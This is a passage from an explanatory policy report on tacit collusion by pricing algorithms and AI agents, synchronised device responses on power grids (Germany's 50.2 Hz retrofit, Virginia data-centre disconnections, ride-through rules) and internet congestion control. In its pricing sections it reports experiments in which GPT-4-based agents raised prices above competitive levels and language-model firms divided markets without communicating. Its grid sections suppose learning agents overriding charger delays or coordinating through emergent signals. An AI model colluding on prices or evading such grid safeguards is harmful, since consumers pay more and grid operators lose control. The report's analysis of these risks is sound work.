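The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour. A station may also adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they predicted which stations would adopt from decisions at brand headquarters, which should depend less on local conditions.

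The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so if a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would be about 2 cents.

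The pattern fits weaker competition much better than it fits improved forecasting alone, because better forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations that were alone in adopting the software. But the data include only prices, not the programs behind them, so it is unclear whether the software punished price cuts or learned to avoid price wars in some other way. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

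Petrol is also unusually well suited to tacit collusion because it is almost identical at every station, people buy it often, and German stations' prices are public. Pricing algorithms might affect margins much less where sellers cannot easily see or match one another's prices. AI agents could make more markets suitable for collusion, since they can read messy product descriptions and compare offers that simpler software could not.

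### Experiments with language models

Language models start with general knowledge about business, so they may not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

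Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Agents charged less if they were told that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales, although they still charged more than competitive sellers would. A firm could therefore cause collusion by accident through the wording of its instructions, and an investigator might find nothing suspicious in them.

These experiments answer the objection about speed, but others remain. The markets had artificial customers and few sellers, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models may collude more readily because they plan better, or less readily because their developers have trained them to follow competition law. The sensitivity to wording also makes it hard to predict how agents with different owners and instructions would behave together.

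Agents can also collude without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with long-term memory divided up markets by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. It also describes a study in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A customer's agent might therefore protect them from high prices less than one would expect.

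### AI traders

Traders with private information face a choice similar to the one sellers face. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price can buy heavily, but this pushes the price up and reveals the information. Speculators who share an informational advantage earn more in total if they all trade cautiously. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated speculators using reinforcement learning could sustain profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and that this made the market less efficient.

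The three economists named two mechanisms of collusion in a 2023 version of the paper. Under a punishment threat, each program treats an unexpectedly large price move as a sign that another program has traded too heavily, and responds by trading heavily for a while, which reduces everyone's profit. Under biased learning, a program that loses money on a few heavy trades through bad luck stops trying them, so it never learns that they are profitable on average.

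In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", arguing that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement. This is partly a dispute about terms, because economists define collusion by rewards and punishments that keep prices high. But he has some grounds for objecting when the word is applied to biased learning, which does not meet the economists' definition either. Biased learning is a mistake that the firms' algorithms share, and a firm with a better algorithm could profit from it. The high profits would probably last only while most firms used similar learning methods.

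Slow learning is less of an obstacle in finance. At ten interactions a second, 850,000 would take about a day. Calvano and colleagues make a similar point about speed but warn that their model of shops does not apply to financial markets as it stands. The evidence on trading algorithms comes from simulations, and nobody has shown that real ones learn to collude. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had invited a revision of the trading paper, according to Dou's university page.

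### Steering buyers towards price cutters

An online marketplace decides which offers customers see first, so it can reward sellers that cut prices. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest examined rules that do this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulated Q-learning sellers. One rule shows customers only the cheapest offers. A second rule also lets a seller that has cut its price keep its prominent position in later periods, as long as it does not raise the price again.

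In theory, these rules can help even if sellers are infinitely patient. They can do this by giving a seller that undercuts a lasting advantage, which raises its profit on the first day and afterwards. If continued prominence gave the seller in the earlier example a profit of 11 per period after its price cut, instead of 6, collusion at 10 would not be worthwhile at any value of δ. In the simulations, the benefits sometimes depended on the rules taking past behaviour into account and treating sellers unequally.

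A platform may not want to use such a rule. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it may earn more from high prices, although it also gains when lower prices bring in more customers. Showing fewer offers also makes it harder for customers to find a product that suits them. Steering works only where buyers rely on a common marketplace, so it would not work for petrol stations, where no platform controls who sees which price.

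The lesson should apply fairly well to AI agents, because steering changes which prices are profitable, regardless of how a seller chooses them. Language models might respond faster than Q-learning algorithms, but they might also find ways around the rule, such as displaying a low price and adding high fees. To prevent this, a platform would have to rank offers by total cost.

### Limits on how often prices change

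A regulator could instead allow sellers to change prices only once a day. A seller who undercut a rival would then keep the extra customers until the next day. Without the limit, the rival's program could match the cut within minutes. The limit would also slow learning, since 850,000 periods at one price a day would take more than 2,300 years.

But a daily limit barely affects a patient seller. For a seller that values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, δ would fall to 0.56 only if each price lasted about five and a half years. Slower learning also matters little if firms train their algorithms in advance or use language models. Calvano and colleagues, citing earlier theory and experiments, note that fixed prices could even help sellers coordinate, because each seller knows that its rival's price won't change for a while.

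If a rule limited only price increases, sellers could still punish a price cut immediately, but they could not quickly return to high prices afterwards. A price war would therefore cost them more, which might make them more afraid to start one. Without good evidence on which effect is larger, it would make sense to try such a limit in some regions first.

### Testing suspect algorithms

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market. They could cut a rival's price in the simulation and see whether the algorithm retaliates, which they could never do with a human manager. The test would also need the rivals' actual algorithms, since coordination depends heavily on which algorithms interact. For a language-model agent, it would also need the exact instructions and model version in use at the time,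 and the supplier may since have withdrawn that version.

### RealPage and the ban on pooling private data

Legal action has gone furthest against software that combines competitors' private data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to US landlords. The federal government sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), alleges that landlords sent RealPage private data every day, including rents in signed leases and future vacancies, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage estimated that it controlled at least 80% of the market for such software.

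The two sides filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). A federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms:

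| What the software does | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommends a rent | It may not use competing landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Trains its models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Estimates local effects | Existing models may not go below state level, and future models trained on private data may not go below national level |
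| Limits price changes | Limits must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own |
| Accepts prices automatically | Each landlord must choose the settings and remain free to reject a price |

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. The settlement makes an exception for buildings with less than two years of their own data, but limits it to try to prevent a shared input from aligning prices. Such a building may borrow data from another owner's building only if that building is in a different metropolitan area and the borrowing owner has no suitable data of its own. Different owners in the same area may not borrow the same data.

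The settlement probably makes landlords' decisions more independent, but many could still use the same model, trained on the same older data. It is too early to know whether rents will fall as a result. A ban on pooling private data also would not prevent the kind of collusion seen in Calvano's experiment, where the algorithms needed only their rivals' visible prices. This is true whether simple programs or AI agents set the prices.

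A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states argue the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their own claims. The federal government has also proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the six landlords. It would bar the company from using other firms' private data, even in pricing software it owns, and from using one of its own properties' private data to price another, according to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The same article describes a growing disagreement between federal appeals courts over when using a shared pricing algorithm breaks the law.

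### State laws in late 2026

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and forbids coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Because a violation requires an agreement or coercion, the law does not cover separate algorithms that learn to collude by themselves.

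A New York law made it illegal for landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped the attorney general from enforcing this provision. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the provision did not distinguish between public and private data, so it probably restricted more speech than necessary. The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026).

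A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including through software, still applies. On 14 October, the attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage had opposed the request by 28 October (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, applies to rent-setting services that use competitors' private information or facilitate parallel pricing. Lowenstein Sandler thinks this narrower focus may make the law harder to challenge on the same grounds.

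The New York ruling makes tacit collusion harder to regulate. A law that covers only private data is easier to defend but misses algorithms that learn from public prices, and extending it to public data may forbid ordinary market research. Rules about how a seller responds to price cuts might avoid this problem, but a regulator would have to distinguish punishment from normal competition, since both involve matching a rival's lower price.

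### Whether collusion is a systemic risk

Collusion keeps prices high and steady without causing a sudden collapse. The market keeps working, and such prices would never trigger a trading halt. Most collusion is therefore not a systemic risk if the term means the loss of a service that the economy depends on. It could be one under the broader definition of Darius and colleagues, which covers harm to a large part of society.

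The harm can be widespread. American households spend on average more than a third of their income on housing, according to the complaint against RealPage. For a tenant who spends a third of their income on rent, a 3% rise in rent takes another 1% of income every month. If many essential goods became slightly more expensive in the same way, the total cost could exceed that of a brief crash, even if no single day looked unusual.

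Competition authorities still seem the right bodies to deal with pricing algorithms that collude on rents and petrol. They can already investigate firms, demand documents and seek changes to software, whereas most tools for financial stability would be useless against them. Calling every widespread overcharge a systemic risk would also make the term less useful to the regulators who have to prevent crashes and bank runs.

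The case for involving financial regulators is stronger when the algorithms trade in financial markets. If speculators hold back their information, prices become less accurate for everyone who relies on them, including lenders who value collateral. Algorithms that have learned to punish rivals might also react to a price move that no rival caused. Many agents could then trade heavily at once and turn an ordinary shock into a larger one. This route to a crash is speculative, although Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has warned that AI agents might learn to manipulate markets together. Competition authorities would need financial regulators' help to investigate such behaviour, because those regulators hold the order records that could reveal it.

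## Preventing synchronised responses on power grids

Pricing algorithms can collude for years without stopping a service, but a power grid can fail within seconds. Its wires store almost no energy, so power stations must produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. Automatic devices check the state of the grid with two measurements:

- Frequency is the number of times a second that alternating current completes a cycle. The target is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply, and it is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid.
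- Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives the current. It varies more from place to place, and it dips sharply near a short circuit until a switch cuts off the faulty line.

Many devices disconnect themselves when the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far from normal, because such conditions can damage them. If thousands of devices have the same cutoff settings, they can all disconnect at once without communicating.

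How fast frequency changes depends on the energy stored in the spinning parts of power stations. If a grid at frequency f stores energy E and suddenly loses supply P, frequency at first falls at a rate of

f × P / (2E).

If a 50 Hz grid that stores 120,000 megawatt-seconds loses 700 megawatts (MW), its frequency falls by about 0.15 Hz a second until something responds. Britain's grid operator normally tries to keep frequency within 0.2 Hz of the target, so on a grid like this one, other equipment would have little more than a second to react.

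### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Under rules from 2005 and 2006, small power plants in Germany had to switch off immediately if frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense for any single plant, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible part at the time.

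Solar power then grew quickly. An Ecofys study found that solar plants with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts (GW) could shut down together at 50.2 Hz if the sun was shining, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry. With the panels at full output, the shutdown could have turned a surplus of 1 GW into a shortage of 8 GW. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 GW.

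Frequencies that high are rare but possible. On 4 November 2006 the continental grid split into three parts, and frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz. The split happened at about 10 p.m., when solar panels were producing nothing.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation from a German forum on grid technology, listed several ways to change the inverters. One was to give different types of inverter different shutdown frequencies. Another was to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as frequency rose.

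Suppose the 9 GW of plants switch off at frequencies spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, so that each rise of 0.1 Hz removes 0.9 GW. A surplus of 0.9 GW would disappear by the time the frequency reached 50.3 Hz, and the other 8.1 GW of plants would stay on. If the plants all shared one threshold, either all 9 GW would switch off or none would, and neither would correct a surplus of 0.9 GW.

Changing the settings took years. FNN had estimated that about 315,000 plants needed new settings, not counting small rooftop systems. An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 allowed three years for the work. By August 2014 Germany had retrofitted about 200,000 plants, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). A May deadline for some 90,000 medium-sized plants had slipped because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers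 all had to take part.

Clean Energy Wire reports that a gradual response has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady frequency in some cases. These cases are better evidence than the absence of a blackout, since frequency rarely reaches 50.2 Hz. The ministry's page also describes a similar problem at low frequency, where many small plants would disconnect below 49.5 Hz and worsen a shortage.

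The German method would work only partly for AI agents. Engineers could calculate the possible loss in advance because they knew the frequency at which the inverters would shut down, but they could not look up the price or forecast at which a learning agent would stop selling power. The inverter that the agent controls could still be made to respond gradually to frequency, whatever the agent decided.

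### Random delays for car chargers

Electric cars can cause a sudden rise in demand because many tariffs become cheaper at a fixed time, such as midnight, and drivers set their cars to start charging then. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 deal with this by requiring new home and workplace chargers to have a randomised delay, which is up to ten minutes by default and which the driver can cancel.

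Take 100,000 chargers that each draw 7 kilowatts (kW), or 700 MW in total:

| Time after midnight | Demand if all start at once | Demand with a random wait of up to ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 700 MW | About 1.2 MW |
| 1 minute | 700 MW | About 70 MW |
| 5 minutes | 700 MW | About 350 MW |
| 10 minutes | 700 MW | 700 MW |

On the grid in the earlier example, the sudden start would lower frequency by about 0.15 Hz in the first second. With the random delay, frequency would at first fall by about 0.0002 Hz a second, and power stations could easily keep up. Because there are so many chargers, the number starting each second would stay close to the average of about 167, typically varying by about 13. The method needs no central controller, and programs on computer networks use similar random waits before retrying failed requests.

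The delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't lower the peak. If every car charges for two hours, demand stays at 700 MW from 12:10 a.m. until 2 a.m. Spreading start times evenly over six hours would lower the peak to about 233 MW, because only a third of the cars would be charging at once. Ten minutes is enough to protect frequency, but a network with a weak local cable might need the longer spread even if it has plenty of power stations.

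A regulator can test the delay on a single charger, but it is harder to show that the delay has helped the grid. One way would be to compare how much demand jumps at the start of cheap periods in areas with many old chargers and in areas with many new ones.

The British rule should work about as well for AI agents, as long as the charger imposes the delay, because the delay then applies whether a driver, a timer or an agent set charging to start at midnight. The weak point is the right to cancel the delay. Few drivers would bother to do this for a few more minutes of cheap power, but an agent whose goal is to cut the bill might do it every night.

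### When a shared price creates a new peak

Changing prices can also bring devices together. If every household's software looks for the cheapest half-hour, much of it may find the same one.

*Agent-based control for decentralised demand side management in the smart grid* (Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulation based on the electricity use of 26 million British homes. Software agents that each planned their own home's consumption could make such similar plans that they created large new peaks in demand. When the agents instead gradually adjusted how long they postponed their use, households' peak demand fell by up to 17%. This result assumes that all the agents follow the researchers' method.

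Gradual adjustment helps keep chargers from all switching periods at once. Suppose the 700 MW of chargers can run in period A or period B, and the busier period always costs more the next night. If all the chargers choose A on the first night and then follow the lower price, they all switch to B on the second night and back to A on the third. The price signal works as intended, but demand in each period keeps swinging between zero and 700 MW.

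If only a random tenth of the chargers in the more expensive period switch each night, demand in A falls from 700 MW to 630, then 567, and reaches about 335 MW after seven switches. It then moves between about 335 and 371 MW, close to an even split. The swing is about a twentieth as large as before, but the chargers take a week to get there, which would be far too slow if they had to respond to a power station that had just failed.

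An agent that learned from past prices might abandon this arrangement, because a charger that switched to B immediately would pay less that week than one that waited its turn. If enough agents switched early, the large swings could return. The grid operator could avoid relying on agents to wait by giving different homes slightly different price schedules, although customers might see that as unfair.

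### How data centres in Virginia disconnected together

On 10 July 2024, data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid in northern Virginia within 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review*.

At about 7 p.m., a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Switches correctly disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Nearby voltage fell six times, each time to between 25% and 40% of normal.

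| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres keep their computers running through such dips with an uninterruptible power supply, which switches to batteries or to a spinning flywheel in an instant. NERC found three main patterns:

- Battery systems usually returned to the grid soon after voltage recovered.
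- Flywheel systems also started a diesel engine, and staff typically had to reconnect the site by hand.
- A counting scheme, which could operate with either battery design, moved the whole site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute. The site then stayed off until staff reconnected it.

The counting scheme caused most of the disruption. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours, and power company equipment disconnected none of it.

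Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. The grid kept working, so this was a near miss rather than a systemic failure. The incident is useful evidence because NERC could trace the loss to particular settings.

The dip times show that a small change by either side would have prevented most of the disconnection. No minute contained more than four dips, so a site set to disconnect after five dips in a minute would have stayed on the grid. The power company could instead have delayed the third dip by another minute and kept the later gaps the same. No minute would then have contained three dips, though the margin would have been only a fraction of a second. Each side had chosen reasonable settings without knowing the other's.

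Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, says in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that developers copied designs from one campus to the next, so that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He adds that switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing power to a rack of computers costs it a great deal. Owners therefore had no reason to wait longer before disconnecting.

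### A second wave in July 2026

Northern Virginia's data centres disconnected again on 22 July 2026, this time taking about 3,800 MW of demand off the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many other eastern states, calls it the largest such event in its history. A mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line caused a fault, and switches again correctly disconnected the line.

The loss came in two waves. First, data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power, which left the local grid lightly loaded and raised its voltage. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes (NERC allows 30) and saw no significant effect on reliability.

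These figures give a rare field estimate of the feedback gain. The second wave was 1,099 MW and the first was 2,970 MW, a gain of about 0.37. If further waves had followed at the same ratio, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but there was no third wave. The estimate is rough because the figures are preliminary and the two waves add up to slightly more than the reported total. It also applies to only one place on one morning. A larger first wave might push voltage past more data centres' limits and produce a higher gain.

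Regulators have chosen to require ride-through, which means that equipment stays connected during a brief disturbance or returns almost at once. A randomised delay would be a poor remedy because data centres would still leave the grid for no good reason, although spreading their disconnections over ten minutes would give operators longer to respond.

### Ride-through rules for data centres

Texas has gone furthest, with a rule for data centres and cryptocurrency mines that its Public Utility Commission approved on 9 July 2026 and that took effect on 1 August. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a NERC review of 26 similar events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025, in which cryptocurrency mines cut their consumption by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of a fault.

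Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, set the Texas rule beside PJM's own proposal and several others:

| Authority | Main requirement after a dip | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | Return to more than 90% of earlier consumption within two seconds of voltage recovering | In force |
| PJM | Much the same, but the two seconds start only when voltage is neither too low nor too high | Proposed |
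| MISO, a grid operator in the central US | Return to more than 90% within one second | Draft |
| Dominion, the power company in northern Virginia | Stay connected through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | A condition for customers |

Dominion's condition closely matches the 2024 event, which had six dips of 42 to 66 milliseconds. The Texas rule would also bar the counting scheme in such a case, because the data centres would have to return within seconds rather than hours. But they could still all drop their consumption together for a second or two, so ride-through rules do more to shorten a shared reaction than to prevent it.

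The US-wide rules are further behind. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first standards for data centres. Under the drafts, summarised in Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), data centre owners would have to give planners data about how their sites behave in a disturbance, follow operators' instructions and record what happens during faults. The drafts do not include rules on which disturbances a site must ride through, but NERC expects to cover that in 2027.

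The recording requirement matters because planners know little about existing data centres. NERC examined data centres with 33,282 MW of load, and grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

The standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Their threshold is 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft covered sites of 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Savalia. A higher threshold spares small companies a lot of work, but 75 sites of 40 MW with the same settings could still remove 3,000 MW of demand at once. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational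 Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas RE's *NERC Computational Load Standards* estimates that FERC will approve NERC's first standards in early 2027.

### Whether the rules work

No field results on compliance with the Texas rule have appeared yet. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) wrote on 19 November that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online. Cooper, who runs ON.energy, presents this as proof that firm regulation can protect reliability without slowing development. Because those facilities had not yet faced a fault, they are better evidence that regulation need not slow development than that it protects reliability.

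The rule also exempts much of the equipment that caused the problem. It generally does not apply to sites that were operating by 14 November 2025 or had signed a connection agreement before then. The requirement for moderate dips applies in full only from 2028. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) says the operator may ask exempt sites to use less power at times to protect the grid. Savalia thinks some existing data centres cannot ride through a dip, and that some design changes would take several years.

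A site that fails to meet the standards has 90 days from ERCOT's request to report the cause, and another 90 days to produce a plan to fix the problem, Utility Dive reports. The commission could ultimately have the site disconnected, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, which also reports that technology companies say the rules could cost them billions of dollars.

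The best test of the rules will be the next fault near a large group of data centres. If the fault is well recorded, engineers could compare new sites with exempt ones that experienced the same voltage dip. The comparison would be close to a natural experiment, though new sites also have newer equipment, and some might have stayed connected without a rule.

Ride-through rules apply equally to all data centres, whether their computers train AI models or store photographs. The rules would still hold if an AI agent managed a site's power, provided the agent could not change the protection settings. If it could, inspectors would have to test the agent as well as the equipment.

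### When the grid needs a fast joint response

Spreading responses out is a disadvantage in emergencies that require many devices to act together. If a 700 MW power station fails, switching off 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each would exactly offset the loss. But if each charger waited a random time of up to ten minutes, only about 12 MW of chargers would have switched off after ten seconds. By then, frequency on the grid in the earlier example would have fallen much too far unless other reserves had acted.

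A shorter wait would help, but it would be better to spread the responses over frequencies instead of over time, as the German retrofit did for solar systems that disconnect when the frequency rises too high. Suppose the chargers switch off at different frequencies between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz. Each fall of 0.01 Hz then removes about 23 MW of demand, and all 700 MW has gone by 49.5 Hz. Only a few chargers stop in a small shortage, but all of them still stop within seconds if the shortage is large.

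The same charger may therefore need both rules. It should wait a random time before it starts charging in response to low prices, but react immediately when frequency falls. After the emergency, chargers should resume at random times, since resuming all at once would cause a second shock. NERC similarly warned that data centres could upset the grid if nobody controlled how quickly they reconnected. PJM plans to set limits in early 2027 on how quickly data centres can change their consumption.

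Staggering responses has few drawbacks if designers plan for it, and how serious they are depends mainly on whether designers can tell a real shortage from a rush by other agents. Frequency makes this fairly easy on a power grid. Price is a less useful signal because either event could cause a very high price.

### A scenario with learning agents

The devices in these cases follow fixed settings. Darius and colleagues constructed a scenario in which AI agents run a smart grid with several levels of control. Its risks include herding, collusion, chaotic prices and emergent communication, in which agents start signalling to each other in ways nobody designed. The scenario does not measure how likely these risks are.

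Learning agents could weaken measures that rely on fixed settings. The German retrofit depended on thresholds staying where engineers set them, but learning agents could drift back towards the same threshold if it earned them the most. Emergent communication could also undermine random delays, because agents that had learned to interpret each other's behaviour might act together again.

Learning could also help, because an agent penalised whenever it added to a peak might find a time of lower demand than any fixed rule would. The scenario was designed to identify risks, so it does not compare them with benefits like this one.

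The frequency and voltage limits in a grid's equipment could contain many of these problems, because an agent that sets prices or schedules does not need to control those limits. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to consider whether AI suits the task, keep people responsible for safety, and make sure the equipment can fail safely if the AI does not work.

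A data centre or power plant that followed this advice would be less likely to cause an accident on its own. But the Virginia data centres failed safely from their owners' point of view, since their computers kept running on backup power. To prevent a joint failure, someone has to collect the settings of many sites and test how they respond to the same event. Grid operators are the natural choice, because they already run such studies for power stations. With agents that keep learning, the operators would have to repeat the tests whenever the agents changed.

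## Congestion control and overload protection in computer networks

Computers on the internet adjust how fast they send data as they go, speeding up while the network can handle the traffic and slowing down when it can't. This differs from power grids, where engineers set most devices' responses in advance. The method, called congestion control, has remained in use for almost 40 years among machines that have different owners and no information about one another.

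### The internet's congestion collapse

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. The two sites were 400 yards apart. This was the first of several such collapses on an internet that had only 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) explains the cause and the remedy that Jacobson developed with Michael Karels.

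A computer sends data in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges them. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender assumes the packet is lost and resends it. The standard timer allowed for too little variation in delay. Once a network was more than about 30% busy, a rise in traffic could make computers resend packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies made the queue longer, so more timers ran out. In a revised version of their 1988 paper, Jacobson and Karels blame the way programmers had implemented the internet's protocols, not the protocols themselves.

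Jacobson's model of a congested network closely resembles the feedback formula for falling prices. If N is the load from new traffic, and γ is the load left over from the last interval (including resent packets) as a share of that interval's load, the load in interval i is

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁.

Here γ acts as the feedback gain, so at 1 or above the load keeps growing until the senders cut back.

The remedy had four main parts:

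- Better timers take account of how much the delay varies, so a sender waits longer when delays are erratic.
- Exponential backoff multiplies the wait each time a sender has to resend the same packet.
- Slow start begins with one packet in transit and doubles the number every round trip.
- Additive increase and multiplicative decrease then take over. The sender allows itself one more packet in transit per round trip while all goes well, and halves the number when a packet goes missing.

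The last part needs a signal that the network is full, and Jacobson used packet loss. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most routes, so a lost packet usually meant that a queue had overflowed. Every network already gave this signal, so nobody had to modify equipment to use it.

Jacobson tested the method with four pairs of computers that shared one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent were repeats, and a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link. The test was small, but the comparison is direct and the difference is too large to be an accident of timing.

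### How two senders reach equal shares

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed why the combination of adding and halving works. In its model, each sender receives only a signal of whether the network is overloaded. Senders have no information about the network's capacity, the number of other senders or how much the others send.

Suppose a link can carry 100 packets a round. Sender A starts with 82 and sender B with 18. Each adds 2 packets a round until the total exceeds 100, and then both halve their rates.

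| Stage | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 82 | 18 | 100 | 64 |
| After one increase | 84 | 20 | 104 | 64 |
| Both halve | 42 | 10 | 52 | 32 |
| After 13 increases | 68 | 36 | 104 | 32 |
| Both halve | 34 | 18 | 52 | 16 |
| After 13 increases | 60 | 44 | 104 | 16 |
| Both halve | 30 | 22 | 52 | 8 |
| After 13 increases | 56 | 48 | 104 | 8 |
| Both halve | 28 | 24 | 52 | 4 |

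When both senders increase their rates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and when both halve their rates, the gap halves too. If they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 64. If they used multiplication for both increases and decreases, A would always send about four and a half times as much as B.

This simplicity leaves some capacity unused, since the total in the example averages only about 78. In the model, all senders are also assumed to cooperate and receive the signal at the same time. In Jacobson's test, two connections got almost twice the data rate of the other two because their receivers ran newer software. He concluded that senders can prevent overload by themselves, but only the equipment where their traffic meets can guarantee fair shares.

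### How retries turn a small fault into an overload

Modern online services are chains of programs that call one another, and the same problem arises when a program gets no answer and tries again. In a blog post on Jacobson's paper, Colyer (2015) applies the paper's lessons to these retries.

Retries help when failures are random. If 1% of requests fail independently, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.01%. But Brooker (2021) warns that engineers who watch only the everyday error rate may keep adding retries, because the rate falls each time. A small outage can then trigger a surge of repeated requests.

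Retries multiply across layers. Suppose a shopping app calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to three attempts. If the database is down, the payment service calls it three times for every request it receives. The order service likewise calls the payment service three times for every request from the app, and the app calls the order service three times. One tap in the app can therefore send the database 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

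Suppose a single service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600, and its callers try each request up to three times. A fault stops the service for a minute, and a queue builds up. When the fault ends, the service starts on the oldest requests, but the callers have already given up on them and sent new ones. If every answer comes too late, the callers keep sending up to 1,800 requests a second, and the service runs at full speed without answering any of them in time.

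### Overloads that outlast their cause

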